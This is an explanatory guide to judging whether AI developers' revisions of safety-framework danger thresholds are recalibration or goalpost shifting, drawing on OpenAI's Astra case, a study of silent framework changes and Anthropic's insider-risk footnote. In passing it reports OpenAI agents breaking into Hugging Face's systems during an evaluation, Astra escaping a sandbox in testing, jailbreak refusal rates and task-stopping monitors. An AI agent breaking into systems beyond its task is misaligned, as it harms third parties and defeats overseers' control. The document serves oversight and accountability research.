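# How to tell a justified revision of an AI danger threshold from goalpost shifting

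## What danger thresholds are and why they get revised

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it will do about the results. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month in which sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to publish one. By the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a framework in print by December 2025. (METR introduced the idea in 2023, so it has a stake in the practice it surveys.)

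Nine of those twelve frameworks contain danger thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt. The developer promises that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then it will have certain protections in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it further. Anthropic (2026), in announcing the third version of its policy, called these "conditional, or if-then, commitments". They are attractive because the developer settles its response before it has a finished product and customers waiting. A later revision can change the "if", the "then", or the testing that connects them.

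Each of the three best-known frameworks has its own vocabulary:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level, for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and need safeguards before release, and a Critical level, for capabilities that open a new kind of route and need safeguards during development too.
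- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has critical capability levels (CCLs), each describing the minimum a model must be able to do to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied each capability level to an AI Safety Level (ASL) and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

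### One threshold, from test to safeguard

OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. OpenAI places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal.

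On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That doubt was enough to trigger some of the safeguards it had tied to that threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, whereas its rule for other advanced models covered only training and evaluation. It also required its strictest security for any work involving the model. Many jobs were paused until engineers had moved them into environments that met the new standard.

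Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developer. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the threshold had been met. Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical.

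The framework then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from people misusing Astra and from Astra acting without authorization. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, and it refused 91.5% of those in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitors that can stop a task partway and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It then judged the safeguards good enough for release.

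The threshold doesn't explain everything that happened that summer. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but it linked that pause to a separate incident as well, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Still, the if-then commitment worked roughly as its designers intended, because a test result led the company to spend money and time that it would otherwise have saved.

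### The revisions so far

All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include provisions for being updated. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

The dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the two editions of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023; *Preparedness Framework*, 2025), and the version list in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. METR lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework without version numbers, so its list shows only the month by which each existed.

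| Developer | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 |
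| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | no number in METR's list | by December 2025 |
| xAI | no number in METR's list | by December 2025 |

Version 3.4 was still the current RSP on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with new laws. OpenAI wrote then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

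Version numbers are a poor guide to which revisions matter. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a complete rewrite that ended the company's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But three of the four small releases that followed, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4, also changed the wording of a danger threshold.

### Why a developer might need to move a threshold

The early frameworks were guesses, because they had to describe dangerous capabilities that no model yet had and the protections those capabilities would require. In 2023 Anthropic made autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other machines and keep itself running, a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it demoted the trigger to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned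 more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the capabilities, at the levels first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. It is believable that Anthropic was correcting an early guess, but the change also loosened its policy.

Some thresholds are hard to define even after years of thought. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company has tried to define as a doubling of the rate of progress. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI systems' capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first reading in 3.1, revised the definition again in 3.4, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

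Tests also become less informative once models reach the maximum score. A full score on ExploitBench gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so the test can't be used to distinguish that model from a stronger one. Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that less would depend on that conclusion. Anthropic had already dropped an earlier rule for a similar reason. The first RSP called for a sixfold buffer between the models being tested and the danger threshold, but Anthropic removed the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support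 one.

Rules also get revised when a threat appears where nobody expected it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal deployments it thought most dangerous, and did not monitor some other runs that used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That revision made the rules stricter, and few people would call it suspect.

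Developers also revise thresholds because regulation requires it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, has signatories define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Once a model reaches the top tier, its developer has to define a new one, so a signatory that never revised its framework would eventually stop complying with the code.

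### Why outsiders are suspicious

In the Astra case, OpenAI defined Critical, chose the tests, decided that the model had met the threshold and then decided that its own safeguards were adequate. Developers normally make these decisions themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version of that framework an improvement overall but found that it still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Legislation has not changed this much. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds.

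Safeguards also burden the developer. OpenAI said its security work in summer 2026 had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The safeguards sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work too. Anthropic acknowledges that its published safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

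A threshold places little burden on a developer while its models are far below it, but a heavy one once a model comes close. The developer is therefore most tempted to revise the threshold just as it starts to restrict what they can do. This is also when they learn the most, because a model near the threshold provides the first real evidence of what the threshold describes, so good reasons and bad motives for a revision tend to appear at the same time.

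A small case from the first year of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how hard it is to tell a justified revision from goalpost shifting. The original RSP required a full round of testing every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and in the next version it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and sensibly explained that the short interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. A critic could reply, also accurately, that the company missed a deadline and then moved it.

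### The counterfactual, and four ways to approach it

A revision is a recalibration if the developer would have made it even if its models had scored differently, because it had learned something about the danger or about how to measure it. A revision is goalpost shifting if the developer made it because a model had reached, or was about to reach, a threshold whose consequence the developer wanted to avoid. The testing interval is a deadline, not a capability level, so the equivalent question is whether Anthropic would have moved to six months if its teams had finished on time. Perhaps it would have, since the complaint about rushed work does not depend on the teams having finished three days late.

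Nobody outside the company can observe whether it would have revised the threshold if the model had scored lower, because there is only one set of scores and the discussions that followed are private. People inside may not know either, since a group can have both a good reason and a convenient one without ever finding out which led to the decision. In some cases, testers examine a model closely because it reached the threshold, and they find it less dangerous than the company had feared. The company would not have learned this from a lower score, and so would have left the threshold alone, but the revision may still be honest. Asking what would have happened with a lower score doesn't settle such cases, so the judgment has to depend more on the quality of the evidence.

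Outsiders therefore work from indirect signs, and four of them are worth checking for any revision.

- **Timing:** did the developer commit to the change before it knew how the relevant model had scored?
- **Direction:** did the change make the threshold, or the safeguards behind it, stricter or looser?
- **Approval:** did anyone who would not bear the cost of compliance have the power to refuse the change?
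- **Reasons:** do the developer's published reasons explain this particular change, and can an outsider check the evidence for them?

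## Finding out what changed between two versions

Readers need to know exactly what the developer changed before they can make any of these checks. Developers' own summaries of their changes are often incomplete, and some developers publish none. Lily Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found that outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening without a changelog.

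*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares versions by tracing commitments from one to the next. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each developer had published about each revision. Seven of the twelve had issued at least two labelled versions. From those seven, Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them. The method works just as well for a single revision and requires only the documents and time to compare them.

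### Getting both texts

Comparing two versions requires the full text of both. This is easy for Anthropic's RSP, because Anthropic lists every version since 2023 on one page. Other companies' old versions are harder to find, and Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages.

Companion documents also matter, because a commitment missing from the new framework may have moved into one of them. For example, some of the RSP's old content is now in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document Anthropic wrote to satisfy new laws. Anthropic publishes a changelog covering four versions of that document, but when Zhu looked for the three earlier texts, the company had withdrawn them from the site that hosts them. Readers therefore have no way to check the changelog against the texts.

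### Tracing each commitment

The next step is to list the commitments in the old version. Zhu counts any sentence that binds the company to a practice, however loosely, from "we must" down to "we may". Plain statements of practice, such as "we test every model", count as the strongest kind of commitment because companies usually write standing rules this way. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count.

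For each commitment, the reader then looks for its counterpart in the new version, meaning the passage that governs the same thing. It may have a new number, sit in a different section or use different words. Each commitment then gets one of five labels, and a sixth covers anything in the new version that has no ancestor in the old one:

- **Kept:** the commitment binds the company as it did before, whatever happened to the wording.
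- **Strengthened:** it now demands more, covers more or applies sooner.
- **Weakened:** it now demands less, covers less or applies later.
- **Removed:** it has no counterpart anywhere.
- **Relocated:** it survives only in a companion document or in a list of non-binding recommendations.
- **Added:** it is new.

If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu labels it weakened, which raises the number of commitments counted as weakened.

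The hard part is deciding whether a change in wording also changes the substance. Zhu calls a change material if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment. The examples in this table come from Zhu's corpus, except the disclosure example, which comes from Anthropic's update log.

| Feature | Example of a material change |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI added that models derived from one below its High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures |
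| Threshold or trigger | Naver, a South Korean internet company, stopped promising a new assessment whenever performance rose sixfold |
| Responsible actor | xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards |
| Strength | Google DeepMind changed a promise that a safety case "will be updated" to one that it "may be updated" |
| Disclosure | Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees |
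| Consequence | Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

If a company promises to test several things "including" cyberattacks and later drops cyberattacks from the list, Zhu treats the change as material, because the old wording guaranteed that every named item would be tested. If the old wording was "for example, cyberattacks", dropping the example doesn't change the commitment. Readers who haven't decided beforehand how to treat dropped items will be tempted to judge them differently for companies they like.

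### Checking the developer's account

After tracing the commitments, a reviewer checks, for each material change, whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The account includes anything the developer itself published about the revision, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every textual difference), but not an employee's personal blog post.

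A change is announced if the developer named the commitment and said what happened to it. It is partly announced if the developer named the commitment, or a recognizable group of commitments that includes it, but did not say what happened to it. It is silent if the developer did neither. A remark that the new version has "refined processes" does not count even as a partial announcement, because nobody could use it to find the commitments that changed.

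OpenAI included a twelve-item change log with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, but left out some of the changes from the Beta edition. In one item, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI did not list the exemption for derived models in the table above, which is in a footnote to the framework. It also did not list that it had reduced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

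Zhu then computes two rates. Both divide by the number of material changes, and they differ in how they treat partial announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### A worked example: RSP 2.2 to 3.0

Anthropic's complete rewrite of its RSP in version 3.0 is a demanding test of the method. Zhu found 69 commitments in version 2.2. Version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four and left nine intact. It also added 26 new commitments, making 86 material changes in all.

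Four commitments from the old text show how the sorting works in practice.

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to monitor models during pretraining and to pause training if one became as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security measures and those measures were not ready. The nearest counterpart in version 3.0 is a promise to delay development as needed, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. This counts as an announced weakening, since Anthropic explained at length in its announcement that it was replacing commitments it could not keep alone with "more realistic" ones.

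The trigger for testing became weaker between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Version 2.2 required a full assessment if a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure of how far a model has been scaled up, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 instead calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

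In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "maintain a list of capabilities" that might need stronger protection than its basic safeguards, though it could not yet say where the threshold should lie. The list had one entry, sophisticated cyberattacks. Version 3.0 contains no such promise, and none of the four rows in its table of thresholds is about cyberattacks. Anthropic did not mention the removal in its account of the changes, so it counts as a silent removal.

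In version 2.2, Anthropic called for plans to audit the security program and said it expected independent testing by well-known experts. The closest remaining text is a sentence in the Frontier Compliance Framework stating that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic did not connect the two in its account, so this change counts as relocated and silent.

Zhu judged that Anthropic had announced 28 of the 86 changes, partly announced 31 and left 27 unannounced. The strict rate is therefore (31 + 27) ÷ 86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31.

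Zhu's scoring is generous to Anthropic in one respect. Version 2.2 included a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic never wrote that it was dropping this promise, but Zhu counted the change as announced because the company had said it was loosening commitments of that kind. The scoring is also harsh, because a single decision, such as replacing the old assessment process, can produce many small changes that are each counted separately. A company that rewrites a whole policy would need a very long changelog to get a low score.

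The most consequential change in version 3.0, the end of the unconditional promise to pause, was also one of the most publicized. Anthropic gave less explanation for an earlier loosening of the same promise. It had originally promised to pause if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and it could use temporary measures in place of the full safeguards. Zhu found no mention of that change in the changelog.

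### How much developers leave out

For eight of the twelve revisions, the developer gave some account of the changes. Zhu found 392 material changes across these eight. By the strict measure, 252 were silent, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). By the lenient measure, 118 were silent, or 30% (26% to 35%). The two measures differ on 134 changes, about a third of the total, where the developer pointed to the right area but left the reader to find the change.

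| Revision | Words in account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
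| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

xAI made the other four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Zhu found no account of any of these changes. The four revisions therefore have no rate, and the averages exclude xAI, the least communicative developer in the study.

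Zhu's category of triggers and thresholds is the most relevant to danger thresholds. It covers when tests must happen and what result counts as crossing a line. Sixty changes in this category came with an account. The strict rate for them was 60%, close to the average, but the lenient rate was only 18%. So developers seldom change a trigger without mentioning the subject at all, but in most cases a reader still has to go to the text to learn what changed.

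These rates all depend on how finely one divides the documents. Splitting one promise into three makes unannounced changes look more common if the developer describes its changes by theme. Zhu therefore recounted by section, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The checking is a bigger worry than the arithmetic. A Claude model first coded the 710 entries using rules Zhu had written. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 found one error. Three fresh runs of the same model differed from Zhu's codes in some way on 249 entries, so Zhu reviewed those again. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the hypothesis. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its own policy accounts for 165 of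 the 392 changes. That is a good reason to have other people or another company's models repeat the coding, though it doesn't show that the Claude models were biased.

The two additional models agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment, scoring at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

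The lenient rate is less reliable than its confidence interval suggests. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu reviewed the disputed entries, mostly because Zhu moved 80 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. "About two-thirds" is therefore more reliable than "about a third", though it includes many changes that the developer had at least hinted at.

### Which changes stay hidden

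Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in all twelve revisions, 230 (75%, interval 70% to 80%) were for the worse, meaning the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Without the mixed cases that Zhu labelled "weakened" by rule, the share is 70%.

The three-quarters figure may overstate the share of changes that weakened frameworks, because the 306 changes exclude 173 additions. If a developer replaced an old commitment with a new one of equal value, only the removal would be counted among the 306. Even on the generous assumption that every addition strengthened a framework, weakenings would still make up 48% of all material changes.

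Developers were also less forthcoming about weakenings. By the strict measure, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). If every change were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Still, the gap runs in the same direction in all of the eight revisions except Anthropic's first. Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 has the best overall score in the table, yet the company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

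The gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure. Developers said nothing about 61 of the 187 weakenings (33%) and about 16 of the 54 strengthenings (30%). The gap comes mostly from partial announcements, which name the subject of a change but not its direction. These cover 37% of weakenings but only 22% of strengthenings.

Microsoft's changelog says the company was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. "Adjusting" is accurate, but someone who read only that description would not know that the interval had doubled.

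The evidence does not show that developers are deliberately concealing these changes. Zhu considers the innocent explanation that people writing a changelog describe the themes they were working on and never see the dozens of smaller edits underneath. That would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not obviously why weakenings are omitted more often. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits organizations' familiar habit of displaying the rules they add and saying less about the ones they relax. This needn't be deliberate either, since the people writing the changelog may simply be proud of the new parts. For a reader judging one revision, an unmentioned weakening is a reason to ask the developer about it, but not evidence about the answer.

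The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has run the same count on, say, hospital protocols or banks' risk policies, so we can't tell whether two-thirds is unusually high. The study covers only published text, and as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

### Why a redline beats a long announcement

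Across the eight revisions, the length of a developer's account was only weakly related to its strict rate (a rank correlation of -0.24). Anthropic's 14,274-word account of version 3.0 had a strict rate of 0.67, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 did better, at 0.48. The number of separate items the developer listed was more strongly related to the rate (-0.58), but eight revisions are too few to measure either correlation precisely, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items with very different results. Itemized changelogs did somewhat better as a group than prose announcements (61% against 70%), but that difference could easily be chance.

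A long announcement mostly explains why the company changed its approach, and that explanation can be thorough, candid and persuasive without identifying the promises the company dropped.

Software produces a redline, so it does not depend on anyone's judgment about what is worth mentioning. Anthropic has posted one for version 2.2 and for each of versions 3.1 to 3.4. Zhu traced the first of the 2026 set, from 3.0 to 3.1, to see how much it added to the written summaries. Anthropic had described the two main edits in that release as clarifications that did not "significantly change the substance" of the policy, and mentioned some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four weakenings and one addition, all visible in the redline. Someone who relied on the two written summaries would have missed two of them by the strict measure and one by the lenient measure.

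The change that neither summary mentioned concerns which of Anthropic's internal models a Risk Report must cover. The other concerns what the company does with staff feedback on those reports. Both are modest, and Zhu uses "material" to mean only that a commitment now binds differently, so Anthropic's description of the release may have been fair. But a reader could not have known that without seeing the edits.

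Redlines also have drawbacks. This one marked fifteen passages, six of them editorial, and the reader has to work out which are which. A redline also doesn't show whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser. Zhu scores redlined revisions as having no silent changes, which is true by definition but makes them look a little better than they are. In a redline of a complete rewrite, nearly all the text would be marked, and the reader would still have to trace commitments one at a time. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0.

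If the developer doesn't provide a redline, a reader with both texts can make one in a minute with the comparison tool in any word processor. A redline is the best starting point for a small revision. For a large one, it is better to list the old commitments first and search the new version for each, because a missing commitment is easy to overlook when the whole document has been rewritten.

### Edits without a new version number

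Everything so far assumes that developers give each new version a new label. Zhu found nine cases where a developer replaced a framework with a different file at the same address or under the same version number. Most of the differences were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some garbled text.

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and by 28 March it had put a different text online under the same version number. The new text dropped the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so the framework now covered only models that exceeded the most capable ones available, not those that equalled them. Meta had also reworded the condition under which it would not release a model. Zhu judged both changes material. Because both texts were labelled version 1.1, two people could each have quoted that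 version accurately and disagreed about what Meta had promised.

A reader who saves a dated copy of a framework on first reading it can compare that copy with later versions. Zhu also recorded a hash for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even a comma is altered. Comparing two hashes takes seconds and shows whether the file has changed.

Few readers will do this for a dozen companies, but the Midas Project, a nonprofit, does some of it for them. Its site, Watchtower, keeps a running log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits that the companies did not announce. The Midas Project does not calculate what share of changes go unannounced, or test whether two people would classify an edit in the same way. It is also an openly critical observer, so its descriptions deserve the same checking as the companies'. Zhu used outside trackers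 only to find versions that might exist, and then went to the original documents for proof, which seems the right way to use Watchtower as well.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's newsletter, Gallagher says that Watchtower tracks violations of safety policies as well as changes to them. Gallagher sorts the cases into companies that evade their rules, ignore them or change them. Comparing texts can't detect violations, because a company can evade or ignore a rule without changing its wording.

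## Was the change made before the results were known?

Medical researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Before a clinical trial begins, they write down which outcomes they will measure and which one, the primary outcome, will decide whether the treatment worked. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever came out well. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless treatment has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one of twenty independent outcomes. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, calls setting outcomes in advance a fundamental principle of trial design, because failing to do so can introduce bias and "creates opportunities for manipulation".

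Researchers can still amend the plan partway through, provided they haven't seen the results. In a blinded trial, the people making the decision don't know which patients received the treatment, so they can't be reacting to how well it is working. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a set of reporting guidelines, includes a model example. Thirty months into a trial, researchers promoted patients' functional independence from a secondary outcome to a primary one at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration. They reported the request, the date and that the trial was still blinded.

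Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the ones registered. If researchers declare the switch, readers can take it into account. If they don't, it counts as misreporting. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their protocols or registry entries. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes, though this ranged from 25% to 96% between journals. For secondary outcomes, the average was 55%. Researchers had also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against such misreporting, but the team judged 58 of the 67 trials misreported and wrote to the journals about each one.

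Naming a danger threshold for an AI is similar to registering a study's outcome measure in advance. A later change to the threshold is easier to trust if the developer made it without knowing the test results.

Anthropic deliberately gave up part of this discipline. Under its first RSP, it specified tests in advance, but version 2.0 required a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair point, since outcome measures such as death and disability don't go out of date the way AI tests do. But the change gives the company more room to choose a measure after seeing how a model performs.

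### Eight days in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened the security requirements in its ASL-3 standard, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model.

ASL-3 security is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Anthropic's protections. The standard lists the attackers Anthropic must be "highly protected" against, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote qualifies the part about employees, which Anthropic worded broadly in version 2.1 and narrowed in version 2.2.

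| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| What makes an insider sophisticated | No definition | Having standing access to "systems that process model weights", or being able to request temporary access |
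| When protection will improve | During preparations for ASL-4 | During preparations for "higher security levels" |

In version 2.2, whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" depends entirely on their access, although most people would take the word to mean skilled. An employee with no skill at stealing therefore qualifies if they can request an hour on the right system.

Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision, amending a footnote", published a redline and gave its reasons in the changelog. The first trigger for ASL-3 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees who might be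 able to steal the weights made little difference. For the other trigger, automated AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage from the inside by AI systems, which doesn't require theft.

Then, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tests related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out. It called the step precautionary, but the RSP required it to treat any model it could not clear as having crossed the threshold.

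Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected the next day. He welcomed the new protections but thought that Anthropic had weakened its standard at the last minute to meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" covered or how many employees could get access to them. He thought that a natural reading could include a large share of the technical staff.

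He also pointed out that the exclusion could weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its employees may not be secure against criminals either. And staff can check whether their company is meeting its security standard by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but this only works if the standard covers theft by employees.

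Greenblatt disputed Anthropic's reasons too. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for purposes unrelated to weapons, and that the model could then spread widely. A stolen model that could automate junior researchers' work might also speed up a less careful developer. Since ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next set of thresholds, he thought the company should judge that security against much more capable systems than Opus 4.

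Greenblatt's most serious question was whether Anthropic had broken its own policy. The RSP required ASL-3 security once the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for it. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before the 14 May revision, and its controls were good enough only for the new wording, it could have been out of compliance until the wording changed. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic could have stayed compliant. For instance, it might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up, which the RSP allowed if they gave the same level of assurance. Or it might have made its decision about Opus 4 only after the revision, with about a week left before release. He thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the standard had been lowered.

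He complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which of these things had happened. He did not think weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and he considered most other companies' policies worse.

Some of Anthropic's new controls make it harder for insiders to steal model weights. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats". So the company may have been protecting itself against some of the insiders it had just excluded from its security requirement, but it no longer had to show that this protection was good enough.

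### Are cloud providers' staff insiders?

The footnote led to a second argument six months later, in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would join Amazon and Google in hosting its models. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, argued that Anthropic was probably violating the RSP. It had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, but its weights were on machines in other companies' data centers. Habryka thought a competent team with an executive's backing and unlimited physical access could extract them.

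Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every deployment environment, including the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. He read "insider" as including people at partner companies with authorized access, and cited a US government definition that seemed to support him. Habryka had asked several people, who all took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic.

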